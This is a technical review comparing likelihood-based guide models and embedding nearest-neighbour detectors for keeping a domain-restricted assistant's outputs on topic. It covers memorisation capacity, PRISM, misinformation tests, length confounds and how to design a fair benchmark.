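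No lossless compressor can shorten every text, because there are fewer short strings of bits than long ones. A compressor that shortens medical text must therefore lengthen something else. But the counting argument doesn't determine which texts become longer, so it doesn't guarantee that the compressor can detect non-medical text. The lengthened texts could all be gibberish, while love poems compress almost as well as medical prose.

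### The argument from limited capacity

A lookup table can compress its own corpus very well. If the operator numbers the 200,000 training answers in PubMedQA, 18 bits are enough to identify any of them, compared with about 2,400 bits for the raw text. But the table has no code for a new answer. A short code length on the corpus therefore doesn't show that a model has learned anything it can apply to new text.

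The case for a guide model is that it has no room for such a table. The argument has four premises:

1. The corpus holds more information than the guide can memorise.
2. To predict the corpus well, the guide must therefore learn regularities that many texts share.
3. These regularities also hold for unseen in-domain text, so the guide gives it a high likelihood.
4. They do not hold outside the domain, so the guide gives foreign text a low likelihood.

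### Whether the guide could memorise the corpus

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the capacity of language models by training them on random text, which has no regularities to learn. Each text had 64 tokens, drawn with equal probability from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained $64 \times 11 = 704$ bits of information. If the trained model could code such a text in 100 bits, it must have memorised the other 604. Summed over $M$ training texts, the amount memorised is

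$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \big(704 + \log_2 G(y_i)\big)$$

As Morris and colleagues added texts, this total rose and then levelled off. They took its highest value as the model's capacity.

GPT-type models can memorise an estimated 3.6 or so bits per parameter. At 16-bit precision, estimates for individual models ranged from 2.86 to 3.94, with a mean of 3.51. Doubling the precision to 32 bits raised the mean only to 3.83, so most of the extra storage was not used for memorisation. These figures are lower bounds, because training may not find the parameters that would memorise the most.

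Other measurements are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) compares the result with an earlier estimate, based on invented facts, of about 2 bits per parameter. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports that a similar test on random data gave 0.78 bits per parameter for a different family of models.

Emde and colleagues' 184-million-parameter medical guide could memorise about 83 MB at 3.6 bits per parameter, 46 MB at 2 bits, and 18 MB at 0.78 bits.

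The PubMedQA training answers take up about 60 MB as raw text, but they contain much less information because English is predictable. On a gigabyte of Wikipedia, Delétang and colleagues found that gzip reduced the text to 32.3% of its size, and Chinchilla 70B, the largest language model they tested, reduced it to 8.3%. At similar rates, the PubMedQA answers would contain between 5 and 19 MB of information. The guide was also trained on answers written by the general model, but these probably add at most half that amount.

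At 3.6 bits per parameter, the guide could memorise its whole corpus several times over, so the premise is false for the running example. Even at 0.78 bits, its capacity roughly equals the highest estimate for the corpus. Many tokens are rare in a medical corpus, so their entries in the vocabulary table may memorise very little. The last column below therefore leaves the table out.

| Medical guide | Capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter | Capacity without the vocabulary table |
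|---|---|---|
| 27.5 million parameters | 12 MB | 1.2 MB |
| 60.3 million parameters | 27 MB | 4.8 MB |
| 184 million parameters | 83 MB | 38 MB |

The two smaller guides might be too small to memorise the corpus, depending on how much the table can store. If an answer holds about 50 bytes of information, a sixth of its raw size, even the largest guide would be too small for a corpus of more than about 1.7 million answers. All the guides would be too small for the billion-passage corpora that make an index expensive, but few operators with a narrow service have a corpus close to that size.

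### From memorising to generalising

Morris and colleagues trained models on short passages from the web. The models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity. With still more training text, they memorised less and predicted new text better. Morris and colleagues theorise that this happens because a full model can save space only by sharing information between texts.

A model that has reached capacity doesn't always generalise. In the paper's experiment with random text, the models reached capacity, but the texts had no shared patterns to learn, so the models memorised less about each one. Medical prose has plenty of regularities, so this objection matters little in practice.

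A model can also generalise long before its training data fills its capacity. Zhang, Qian and colleagues trained guides by Emde and colleagues' method on corpora of different sizes and tested them on new medical and off-topic answers written by Llama-3-8B. The AUROC was 0.948 with 5,000 training answers, 0.966 with 15,000 and 0.959 with 200,000. Five thousand answers hold about 0.25 MB of information, roughly a three-hundredth of the largest guide's capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter, so that guide had room to memorise them all.

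However, memorisation affects the scores. Morris and colleagues tried to tell from a text's likelihood whether it had been in the training data. For a model with 124 million parameters, their F1 score fell from 0.98 with 1.5 million training texts to 0.53 with 13.6 million, where random guessing scores 0.5. Emde and colleagues' guide has more parameters and was trained on far fewer texts, with 50 passes over PubMedQA and another 50 over the general model's answers. It probably gives its training texts much higher likelihoods than new medical text. The operator therefore has to set the threshold on texts the guide was not trained on, as with nearest-neighbour distances.

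The claim that the guide compresses its corpus looks even weaker when the model's size is counted, as it strictly should be, because a receiver needs the model to decode the text. The guide is 0.37 GB, about six times the size of the text it is supposed to compress. Delétang and colleagues found the same problem with Chinchilla 70B, whose compressed version of a gigabyte of Wikipedia was 140 times the size of the original when they counted the parameters.

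Prequential coding, which they mention as an alternative, avoids sending the model. The sender and the receiver start with identical untrained models. They code one text, train both models on it, and move on to the next. For a corpus of $M$ texts, the total length is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} -\log_2 G_{i-1}(y_i)$$

where $G_{i-1}$ has trained only on the texts before $y_i$. Each text is new to the model when its turn comes, so a short total means that the model predicts unseen corpus text well. This is a better foundation for the compression argument because it works for a guide of any size. But it replaces a deduction from the guide's size with a measurement on new text, and the result may change if the new text comes from somewhere other than the corpus.

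### New medical text from the same source and from elsewhere

Emde and colleagues tested their detector on PubMedQA answers that they had held back from training. At the best threshold, it rejected 1% of these answers and 99% of the off-topic ones. The held-back answers are the easiest kind of unseen text to recognise because, like the training answers, they are conclusions from research abstracts.

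Their experiment with medical questions from MMLU is a harder test. They counted a question as a success only if Llama-3-8B chose the right option and the detector accepted the correct answer. They set the detector's threshold to guarantee an upper limit on the probability that the system would return any of their off-topic test answers. With a limit of $10^{-10}$, the success rate on the medical MMLU questions was 14.1%. On PubMedQA it was 47.7%, down from 73.4% without a detector.

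Even with the threshold for a limit of 1, which guarantees nothing because no probability exceeds 1, the MMLU score was only 37.1%. A looser threshold gave 65%. Llama-3-8B can therefore answer at least 65% of the questions correctly, and the stricter threshold lost at least 28 percentage points by rejecting correct answers.

Emde and colleagues explain the loss by comparing likelihoods. Under the guide, the likelihoods of the MMLU answers mostly overlapped with those of PubMedQA, but a long tail of them were as low as those of the off-topic text. The correct answer to one question about Graves' disease, for example, is "It is a cause of ophthalmoplegia". This is sound medicine, but it doesn't read like the conclusion of a research study. Some questions are also at the edge of the domain, since the selection includes high-school chemistry and psychology.

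Emde and colleagues believe that training the guide on similar exam answers would help considerably. If so, the guide learned partly the patterns of research abstracts from PubMedQA, not just those of medicine. An operator whose corpus comes from a single source should expect the same problem, because a model compresses a corpus better by learning whatever is predictable in it, including its style.

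The comparison of guide sizes doesn't suggest that limited capacity helps either. If having fewer parameters forced a guide to learn more useful regularities, the 27-million-parameter guide should have done well, but it was the worst on most measures. Results were mixed beyond 60 million parameters, so a guide apparently needs enough parameters to learn the domain but gains little from more unless the corpus also grows.

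### Regularities that extend beyond the domain

Much of what a guide learns from medical text is ordinary English, which also helps it predict tax advice. The last premise can therefore be only partly true, and Delétang and colleagues show how badly it can fail. They used language models trained mainly on text to compress pieces of photographs and recorded speech, with the raw data converted to characters. In their main results table, Chinchilla 70B reduced the images to 48.0% of their original size and the speech to 21.0%, though the abstract gives 43.4% and 16.4%. PNG, a format designed for images, reduced the images to 58.5%, and FLAC, designed for audio, reduced the speech to 30.3%.

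Delétang and colleagues attribute this to in-context learning, a large model's ability to pick up a pattern from the data it is processing, without further training. A detector that relied on such a model could fail on a long off-topic answer, because halfway through, the model may have adapted to the new subject and be predicting it well.

Small models trained on a single kind of text behaved differently. Delétang and colleagues trained three of them on Wikipedia alone.

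| Model | New Wikipedia text | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 parameters | 30.9% | 194.0% | 146.6% |
| 800,000 parameters | 21.7% | 185.1% | 131.1% |
| 3.2 million parameters | 17.0% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Chinchilla 70B | 8.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

The figures are compressed size as a share of raw size, and the Wikipedia column includes the tenth of the text that the three small models trained on. The small models made images and speech larger, and the one that compressed Wikipedia best enlarged them the most. This supports Emde and colleagues' decision to train a small guide from scratch. But a photograph differs much more from Wikipedia than a tax question does from medical text, so the experiment shows only that the premise holds for small models when the data is very different from their training text.

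Emde and colleagues found a failure in their experiment with newsgroup posts. Some sequences that repeated the same few words, such as "Nanaimo British Columbia", had the highest likelihoods of all under both the guide and the general model.

Mathematics is a more serious case because users might ask for it. Zhang, Qian and colleagues noticed that the guide trained on all 200,000 PubMedQA examples often accepted mathematical text, perhaps because research conclusions contain many numbers. Its AUROC was still 0.982 on 900 maths questions, but fell to 0.914 on 100 maths problems that a language model had rewritten as medical stories.

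They conclude that guides trained from scratch are easily tricked by such stories, citing an F1 score of 0.482. That score understates the guide's performance. The guide caught 86 of the 100 disguised problems but wrongly rejected 17.1% of the medical answers, and the F1 score is low largely because there were about ten medical answers for each maths problem. Some of the stories also involved calculating a dose, which many operators would want a medical assistant to do.

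### PRISM: a pretrained guide

PRISM, by Zhang, Qian and colleagues, uses a pretrained Llama-3.2-1B as its guide. This model encodes broad knowledge of language and the world, but it also predicts out-of-domain text well, so they train it to assign higher likelihood to in-domain text and lower likelihood to out-of-domain text. The rest of the detector works like that of Emde and colleagues, with Llama-3-8B as the general model.

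The training data include 20,000 PubMedQA examples and about as many out-of-domain texts, taken from SQuAD, users' conversations with ChatGPT and synthetic conversations written by a Llama model. The synthetic conversations give the guide examples of how a model related to Llama-3-8B writes about other subjects. Training adjusts only about 5.6 million parameters.

PRISM comes in four versions with different training objectives:

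- Gradient ascent minimises $-\log G(y)$ averaged over in-domain texts plus $\log G(y)$ averaged over foreign texts.
- Negative preference optimisation keeps the in-domain term but replaces the foreign term with one that levels off as the likelihood approaches zero.
- Direct preference optimisation pairs a random in-domain text $y_{\text{in}}$ with a random foreign text $y_{\text{out}}$ and minimises
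$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{G(y_{\text{in}})}{G_0(y_{\text{in}})} - \beta\log\frac{G(y_{\text{out}})}{G_0(y_{\text{out}})}\right)$$
where $G_0$ is a fixed reference model, $\beta$ is a positive setting and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$.
- Binary classification adds an output layer that computes one score $s(y)$ for the whole text. With $z = 1$ for in-domain texts and $z = 0$ for foreign ones, it minimises
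$$-z\log\sigma(s(y)) - (1-z)\log\big(1-\sigma(s(y))\big)$$

Direct preference optimisation rewards only the gap between the likelihoods of the medical and foreign texts. If training halves both likelihoods, the objective doesn't change, so the guide can get worse at predicting medical text as long as its prediction of foreign text worsens more.

The table gives the AUROC for each guide. "Original answers" come from the same datasets as the training texts. "Generated answers" are Llama-3-8B's responses to the same prompts, which are closer to what a deployed detector would score. LMSYS-Chat and WildChat are collections of real conversations between users and language models, and PRISM did not train on either.

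| Guide | Original answers | Generated answers | LMSYS-Chat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained, untuned | 0.286 | 0.264 | 0.187 | 0.148 |
| From scratch, 20,000 examples | 0.995 | 0.964 | 0.973 | 0.990 |
| From scratch, 200,000 examples | 0.990 | 0.959 | 0.970 | 0.993 |
| PRISM, gradient ascent | 0.997 | 0.993 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| PRISM, negative preference | 0.997 | 0.990 | 0.990 | 0.995 |
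| PRISM, direct preference | 0.996 | 0.984 | 0.989 | 0.991 |
| PRISM, binary classification | 1.000 | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.998 |

The untuned guide did much worse than chance, usually ranking medical answers as further outside the domain than off-topic ones. This is probably because both models predict everyday text well, while the larger one has a bigger advantage on technical medical text. Broad knowledge does not help a likelihood detector unless the guide also has information about the domain's limits.

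On generated answers, all four versions of PRISM did better than the guides trained from scratch, but by no more than about 0.03 in AUROC. The classifier's false rejection rate on these answers was 8.6%, close to the 8.7% for the guide trained from scratch on 20,000 examples, while gradient ascent reduced it to 3.1%. The difference was larger on maths problems in medical stories, where every version of PRISM had an AUROC of at least 0.996.

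These results don't show how much of the improvement comes from pretraining. PRISM's guide is pretrained, but it is also over five times larger than Emde and colleagues' guide and trains on examples of what to reject. Tuning a pretrained guide on medical text alone would have separated the effects, but Zhang, Qian and colleagues did not do this. They argue that foreign examples are easy to find, since an operator can take a general collection of conversations and remove the medical ones. This is true for ordinary requests, but the operator must again guess what else users will try. The LMSYS-Chat and WildChat results are reassuring, although both collections resemble the conversations in PRISM's training data.

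The guide's size also seems to matter for at least one version. When Zhang, Qian and colleagues replaced the Llama guide with Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller pretrained model, the classifier remained nearly perfect, but gradient ascent had a false rejection rate of 10.4%, higher than in either test with Llama.

PRISM with binary classification is no longer a language model, and its score is not a code length. Its success therefore supports training a classifier when the operator has examples of both kinds of text, but not the claim that compression makes a good detector.

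### The medical misinformation test

Zhang, Qian and colleagues also tested whether the guides could reject medical text that was false. They reversed the correct answers to PubMedQA questions and had a Llama-3 model write convincing explanations for the wrong answers. These explanations share their subject and much of their vocabulary with true medical text, so a guide that has learned only how medical text usually sounds should have trouble rejecting them.

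| Guide | AUROC on false medical answers |
|---|---|
| Pretrained, untuned | 0.841 |
| From scratch, 20,000 examples | 0.737 |
| From scratch, 200,000 examples | 0.801 |
| PRISM, gradient ascent | 0.835 |
| PRISM, negative preference | 0.852 |
| PRISM, direct preference | 0.860 |
| PRISM, binary classification | 0.924 |

The untuned guide, which was useless at recognising the domain, beat both guides trained from scratch. Zhang, Qian and colleagues take this as evidence that training from scratch on limited data produces a model that represents meaning and facts poorly. They suggest that gradient ascent did slightly worse than no tuning because it damaged some of what the model had learned in pretraining. More medical data did help here, as the guide with 200,000 examples did better than the one with 20,000.

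The untuned guide's score has another possible explanation. A Llama model wrote the false answers, and another Llama model supplies the numerator of the likelihood ratio. This second model would tend to give text in its own style a high likelihood, which raises the ratio and makes the text look out-of-domain. If the true answers in the test were the original research conclusions, a detector could have separated true from false answers partly by recognising machine-written text.

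A false medical answer is still in-domain text, so the test measures a guide's understanding more than its ability to recognise a domain. That understanding could still help it recognise unseen in-domain text, such as a correct exam answer that looks nothing like a research abstract.

### The encoder is a compressed model too

Those who favour embeddings can reply that a nearest-neighbour detector also accepts any unseen text that the encoder places close enough to a stored passage.

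The argument from limited capacity works better for the encoder than for the guide. RoBERTa's developers trained it on about 160 GB of text. If each of its 125 million parameters holds 3.6 bits, it could memorise about 56 MB, a tiny fraction of the information in that text. Morris and colleagues measured the 3.6 bits on a different type of model, so the figure is rough, but RoBERTa certainly had to learn regularities instead of storing its training data, whereas Emde and colleagues' guide did not have to.

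Nearest-neighbour methods can also use compression to measure similarity. Delétang and colleagues mention researchers who classify texts with gzip and a nearest-neighbour rule. Such methods treat two texts as similar if they compress much better together than separately. For two passages that take 100 bytes each on their own, a combined size of 130 bytes means gzip has found a lot of shared wording, while 195 bytes means it has found very little. An operator could use the same measure to compare an output with the corpus without a neural network, but gzip recognises only repeated strings and would miss most paraphrases.

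The encoder has learned about far more than medicine. The untuned Llama guide showed that such breadth is a problem for a likelihood detector, which has to assign tax advice a low likelihood. A nearest-neighbour detector still works because its encoder only has to place tax advice away from the medical passages in the index, which define the domain.

Both sides therefore rely on compression, but they disagree about which text the detector should compress. Suppose the assistant gives a good answer about a rare disease that the corpus never mentions. A guide trained only on the corpus assigns the disease's name a low probability, and only the medical prose around the name is familiar to it. An encoder trained on other texts about the disease can place the answer near passages on related conditions. But because of its broad training, it may also place an answer about the same disease in dogs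 nearby, and an operator may not want the assistant to give veterinary advice.

For a corpus like PubMedQA, which covers the domain in only one style, the MMLU results are a strong reason to prefer broad pretraining. They don't show that embeddings would have done better, because neither Emde and colleagues nor Zhang, Qian and colleagues tested an embedding detector on those questions. A fair comparison would give a pretrained guide and an encoder the same 20,000 PubMedQA answers and no foreign examples, then measure how many correct MMLU answers each rejects.

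## Which method detects more accurately

Only a few studies compare likelihood and embedding scores on the same text, and their results conflict. Embedding distances clearly beat likelihoods in two studies of generated text. In a third study, a likelihood ratio from much larger language models matched or beat most of the embedding methods.

All these comparisons use older language models, ranging from GPT-2 to Llama 2 and Mistral 7B, and their usual encoder is RoBERTa, which dates from 2019. None of them compares the two methods on the outputs of a current assistant. Emde and colleagues and Zhang, Qian and colleagues score answers from the somewhat newer Llama-3-8B, but neither group includes an embedding detector. The earlier comparisons are therefore more useful for learning what kinds of error each method makes than for predicting its accuracy today.

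### Summaries and translations

Ren and colleagues compared the two methods most directly on outputs. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarisation model, on BBC news articles, then gave it documents from other sources. They scored each summary by its perplexity under PEGASUS and by its distance from the BBC reference summaries in embedding space. A summary counted as out-of-domain if its source document was out-of-domain. The figures are AUROCs.

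| Source of the documents | Perplexity | Mahalanobis distance | Relative Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and the Daily Mail | 0.424 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| 38 news publications | 0.665 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Forum discussions | 0.800 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.851 | 0.985 | 0.998 |

The results for an English-French translation model were similar. The AUROC for perplexity ranged from 0.343 to 0.657 across nine foreign test sets. The AUROC for the relative Mahalanobis distance was at least 0.786 on every set except the legal text, which no score could identify.

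The relative distance had the advantage of a background distribution, while perplexity had no second model for comparison. The plain Mahalanobis distance had no background distribution either, but it still beat perplexity on all 14 foreign sets.

A more serious problem is that this kind of perplexity doesn't measure whether a summary belongs to the domain. PEGASUS wrote each summary and then scored it with the source document as context, so the perplexity measures the model's confidence in its own words. When the documents came from CNN, a common failure was the summary "All images are copyrighted". PEGASUS must give this sentence a fairly high probability to keep writing it, so the sentence has low perplexity. Ren and colleagues did not test a likelihood ratio or a guide model, which would score the sentence without the article.

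Darrin and colleagues also took likelihoods from the model that generated the output. They tested small translation models and a chatbot for goal-directed conversations. The foreign inputs were in a closely related language (Catalan for a Spanish model, for example), from another domain such as law or medicine, or from other kinds of conversation.

They also tried scores that use the whole distribution over next tokens, not just the probability of the token the model chose. One is the Rényi divergence between the distribution $p$ and a uniform distribution $u$ over the vocabulary $\Omega$:

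$$D_\alpha(p \,\|\, u) = \log|\Omega| + \frac{1}{\alpha - 1}\log\sum_{i \in \Omega} p_i^{\alpha}$$

The divergence is zero when every token is equally likely and grows as the model becomes more certain. Lower values of $\alpha$ give more weight to improbable tokens. The software averages the divergence over the output. The table also includes their detector that finds the closest reference output.

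| Score | Other language | Other domain | Other conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood of the output | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Rényi divergence from uniform | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Closest reference output, by token probabilities | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

The Mahalanobis distance beat the plain likelihood in every column, but the best score in each column came from output probabilities, so these contained useful evidence that the likelihood of the chosen tokens did not capture. In a test with BLOOMZ, a multilingual model that had little or no training in German, all the scores did worse at recognising German text. The likelihood had an AUROC of 0.54, the Mahalanobis distance 0.66 and the closest reference output 0.71.

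Darrin and colleagues also measured how each detector affected translation quality. With thresholds set to reject about a fifth of in-domain translations, the likelihood detector rejected 24.2% of out-of-domain translations and the Mahalanobis detector 62.7%. Yet the average BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, rose by 4.7 points for the translations that remained after filtering with the likelihood detector and fell by 0.7 with the Mahalanobis detector. The likelihood detector missed most out-of-domain translations but was good at finding bad ones, as one would expect from a measure of the model's confidence.

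The same experiment shows that the detector with the higher AUROC can be worse at the threshold in use. For text in a related language, the Mahalanobis distance had a much higher AUROC than the likelihood, but at this threshold it rejected slightly fewer foreign translations, 60.1% compared with 64.6%.

### Ratios from larger language models

Zhang and colleagues tested the likelihood ratio between a base model and a fine-tuned copy. With newsgroup posts as the domain, they compared its results with those Uppaal and colleagues had published for RoBERTa without fine-tuning.

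| Foreign text | Single likelihood, Llama 2 7B | Ratio, Llama 2 7B | Mahalanobis distance, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Sentence pairs from news and Wikipedia | 0.063 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Whole film reviews | 0.755 | 1.000 | 0.990 |

The likelihood ratio and the Mahalanobis distance are both so close to perfect that the test can't show which is better. The results also show that a study's conclusion about likelihood depends heavily on whether the researchers used one model or two.

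Out-of-domain requests to digital assistants were harder to detect because they resemble in-domain ones in length and tone. Zhang and colleagues reran the competing methods on the same data split for this test. One of these methods uses contrastive learning, which typically trains an encoder to place related texts close together and unrelated ones far apart.

| Score | Needs category labels | ROSTD | SNIPS | CLINC150 |
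|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single likelihood, Llama 2 7B | no | 0.960 | 0.912 | 0.821 |
| Ratio, Llama 2 7B | no | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.917 |
| Contrastive learning | no | 0.990 | 0.963 | 0.902 |
| Mahalanobis distance | yes | 0.998 | 0.978 | 0.982 |

Among the methods that need no labels, the ratio did best on all three collections, by between 0.004 and 0.030. The Mahalanobis distance, which needs labels, beat it on ROSTD and, by a wide margin, on CLINC150. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the labels matter most on CLINC150 because it has 150 categories. An operator without labels would have to cluster the corpus instead, which might recover only part of the benefit.

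Model size may explain much of the ratio's success. Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which contrastive learning beat the ratio, but that study computed the ratio with GPT-2. They attribute their opposite result to using larger models, though going from 7 to 13 billion parameters made almost no further difference. In the newsgroup test, the 7-billion-parameter model was more than 50 times the size of the RoBERTa encoder. Embedding methods might also improve with a larger encoder, but Zhang and colleagues don't report testing this.

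### A change of topic or a change of style

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* divides a text into semantic features $s$, which help to predict its category, and background features $b$, which do not. If the two are independent, the negative log-likelihood is a sum:

$$-\log_2 p(x) = -\log_2 p(s) - \log_2 p(b)$$

A single likelihood therefore responds to changes in either part, but ordinary variation in one can hide a change in the other. Suppose $s$ is a text's topic and $b$ its style, and an off-topic text costs 5 bits more than an in-domain one because of its topic. Ordinary differences in topic have a standard deviation of 2 bits, and ordinary differences in style have one of 10 bits. If both follow a Gaussian distribution, the AUROC is

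$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{5}{\sqrt{2}\sqrt{2^2 + 10^2}}\right) \approx 0.64$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the detector could ignore style, the AUROC would be $\Phi\big(5/(2\sqrt{2})\big) \approx 0.96$. A likelihood ratio can come close to this if the style term cancels, and an embedding can if the encoder discards most of the style.

The paper tests single likelihoods from GPT-2 models, each fine-tuned on the domain. One domain is the five most frequent categories in a collection of HuffPost news, and the foreign text comes from the other categories, so the two differ mainly in topic. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.602, while the confidence of a RoBERTa classifier trained on the five categories reached 0.789. On Wikipedia articles, with four categories as the domain, perplexity reached 0.754 and the classifier's confidence 0.888.

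The paper includes no embedding distances, but two other groups measured them on the same news collection. Uppaal and colleagues used RoBERTa with and without fine-tuning. Baran, Baran and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned RoBERTa to classify text and compared eight detectors on it in *Classical Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Benchmark in Text Classification Tasks*. None of the eight uses a language model's likelihood.

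| Score on news from other categories | Model | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | GPT-2, fine-tuned on the domain | 0.602 |
| Mahalanobis distance, Uppaal and colleagues | RoBERTa, not fine-tuned | 0.550 |
| Nearest neighbours, Uppaal and colleagues | RoBERTa, not fine-tuned | 0.816 |
| Nearest neighbours, Uppaal and colleagues | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on categories | 0.925 |
| Nearest neighbours, Baran and colleagues | RoBERTa, fine-tuned on categories | 0.801 |

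All the nearest-neighbour figures are well above the perplexity figure. This suggests that nearest neighbours detect a new topic better than a single likelihood does, but the comparison is rough because each group divided the categories differently. It also doesn't cover likelihood ratios, which did well on the SNIPS requests, where mainly the topic changes.

Even 0.816 is poor for someone running the detector. With a threshold that accepted 95% of in-domain news, the nearest-neighbour detector without fine-tuning also accepted 84.5% of out-of-domain news. Fine-tuning on the categories reduced this to 46.5%, but it again requires labels.

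Both the paper and Baran and colleagues tested changes of source on three collections of reviews: sentences from film reviews, whole film reviews, and Yelp reviews of businesses. Both also measured classifier confidence with RoBERTa, so comparing those results gives a rough check on how far their set-ups differ.

| Domain | Foreign text | Perplexity | Confidence, same study | Nearest neighbours | Confidence, same study |
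|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film sentences | Film reviews | 0.979 | 0.662 | 0.872 | 0.832 |
| Film sentences | Business reviews | 0.987 | 0.575 | 0.878 | 0.757 |
| Film reviews | Film sentences | 0.969 | 0.826 | 0.978 | 0.853 |
| Film reviews | Business reviews | 0.779 | 0.671 | 0.975 | 0.760 |
| Business reviews | Film sentences | 0.989 | 0.859 | 0.985 | 0.916 |
| Business reviews | Film reviews | 0.866 | 0.618 | 0.847 | 0.795 |

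Perplexity and nearest neighbours perform almost equally well on average, at 0.93 and 0.92. Perplexity looks better when the domain is film sentences, but its lead of about 0.11 is smaller than the difference between the two studies' own figures for classifier confidence, which reaches 0.18 on the same pairs. The two methods differ by more than that only on film reviews versus business reviews, where nearest neighbours lead by 0.196.

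That pair also shows why these categories don't quite fit an operator's needs. The paper treats the move from films to businesses as a background change because the classifier is still telling positive reviews from negative ones. But an operator with a film assistant would call a restaurant review off topic. "Background" changes in this research can therefore include the changes of subject an operator wants to catch, so the finding that likelihoods are good at detecting background changes doesn't mean they detect only style.

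Unusual wording separates the methods more sharply. In the paper, with ordinary sentence pairs as the domain, perplexity identified pairs built from fixed templates with an AUROC of 0.983, compared with 0.550 for classifier confidence. But when the researchers added "and true is true" five times to ordinary text, perplexity's AUROC was only 0.196, because repetition is easy to predict. Baran and colleagues made nonsense headlines by drawing words at random from all the headlines in a category. Nearest neighbours, the best of their eight methods, reached only 0.676, so the encoder seems to respond mostly to which words are present. These weaknesses matter little for a general model that writes fluent sentences, but more if an attacker can make the model produce odd text.

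An operator who is mainly concerned about new topics therefore has reason to prefer nearest neighbours or a likelihood ratio to a single likelihood. The studies don't establish whether nearest neighbours or a ratio is the better choice. Only Zhang and colleagues tested ratios of large models, and their newsgroup comparison was too easy to reveal a difference between the methods.

### How length can produce a high score

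Suppose a medical assistant gives five in-domain answers of 24, 33, 41, 48 and 60 words, and five off-topic answers of 2, 3, 5, 9 and 30 words. A detector that ignores content and rates shorter answers as more likely to be off-topic correctly ranks 24 of the 25 pairs of one in-domain and one off-topic answer. Its one error comes from the 30-word off-topic answer, which is longer than the 24-word medical one. Its AUROC is therefore 24/25, or 0.96.

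Length can also make a useless language model look like an excellent or terrible detector. For example, a model that has learned nothing about the domain might assign every word a negative log-likelihood of 5 bits.

| Domain answers | Foreign answers | AUROC of total likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| The five long ones | The five short ones | 0.04 |
| The five short ones | The five long ones | 0.96 |

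A longer answer has a lower total likelihood, so the detector rates it as further outside the domain. If the model has learned nothing, swapping the two groups of answers therefore turns a very poor result into a very good one without any change to the model. Dividing the log-likelihood by the number of words gives every answer the same score, so the AUROC becomes 0.5, as it should for such a model.

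Zhang and colleagues' score of 0.008 with film sentences is a real example, since reversing the verdicts would have scored 0.992. They think length explains this. If so, length alone nearly separates the two collections, and the perfect scores of the ratio and the embeddings on this pair are much less impressive.

Dividing by length removes this error from likelihoods, but length can affect embeddings as well. Baran and colleagues used news headlines as one of their domains. The headlines and the film sentences both average about 10 words, while whole film reviews average 231. Nearest neighbours had an AUROC of 0.998 on the long reviews and 0.964 on the film sentences. Baran and colleagues think the film sentences were harder because they contain so few words, but another reason may be that length couldn't help distinguish them from the headlines. ViM, which combines embeddings with a classifier's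 outputs, did worse on the long reviews (0.906) than on the film sentences (0.960).

Vocabulary can make a test too easy even when the lengths match. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* includes a simple classifier that uses only word counts and trains on examples of both the domain and the foreign text. Its AUROC was at least 0.967 on all 12 pairs of datasets from different sources, but 0.720 on the news categories. Comparing these scores with a real detector's isn't fair, because a real detector has no examples of the foreign text to train on. But they show that many of the standard pairs differ in obvious ways, so a detector that scores well on them may not do as well at noticing when a medical assistant gives advice about pets.

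### Inputs and outputs give different answers

Many of these experiments score text that people wrote, such as posts, reviews and requests. An operator who applies the results to model outputs has to assume that they carry over, and there is evidence that they might not.

Ren and colleagues computed the same distances for the documents given to their summarisation model. On CNN and Daily Mail data, the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.651 for the articles and 0.944 for the summaries. They suggest that the outputs were easier to detect because PEGASUS sometimes produced repetitive or irrelevant summaries of out-of-domain articles, and these look very different from good summaries. For translation, the inputs were usually slightly easier to detect than the outputs.

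If their explanation is right, the embedding detector succeeded partly because the general model produced garbled writing when given unfamiliar text. A capable assistant usually answers a tax question clearly and in much the same tone as a medical one, so the detector has to recognise the subject without garbled writing as a clue.

Likelihood ratios were also more accurate on outputs than on inputs in tests by Zhang and colleagues. They tested a legal chatbot, using general-knowledge questions from SQuAD as the foreign text. The ratio had an AUROC of 0.908 on the chatbot's answers but 0.246 on the questions, so it usually ranked legal questions as more foreign than the general ones. For a mathematics model tested with the same foreign questions, the AUROC was 0.638 on answers and 0.214 on questions.

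Measured accuracy also depends on how a benchmark labels outputs. If a user asks a health assistant for tax advice and it replies that it can only discuss health, the prompt is off topic but the output is what the operator wants. A benchmark that labels outputs by their prompts would label this refusal as outside the domain and count it as an error if a detector accepts it.

### Designing a fair test

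A fair test would have one current assistant write all the outputs, so that a detector couldn't separate them by recognising different authors. People would then label each output as in or out of the domain. They should see the prompt, since a short output can be unclear without it, but base the label on the output itself.

The outputs should vary topic and style separately. For a corpus of medical abstracts, the test would need four groups.

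| | Written like the corpus | Written in plain, friendly English |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Conclusion of a drug trial: accept | Advice on a headache: accept |
| Not medical | Conclusion of a study of medieval trade: reject | Rules of a card game: reject |

A detector that responds only to style would accept everything in the left column and reject everything in the right. It would score perfectly on a benchmark with only drug trials and card games, but would get half the outputs wrong on one with all four groups. The non-medical groups should also include close subjects such as veterinary advice, since love poems are too easy to distinguish from medical text.

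Each group should have the same spread of lengths. Researchers can check this by using the number of words in each text as a detector and confirming that its AUROC is close to 0.5. They should also report the results of the word-count classifier described above, to show how well vocabulary alone separates the groups.

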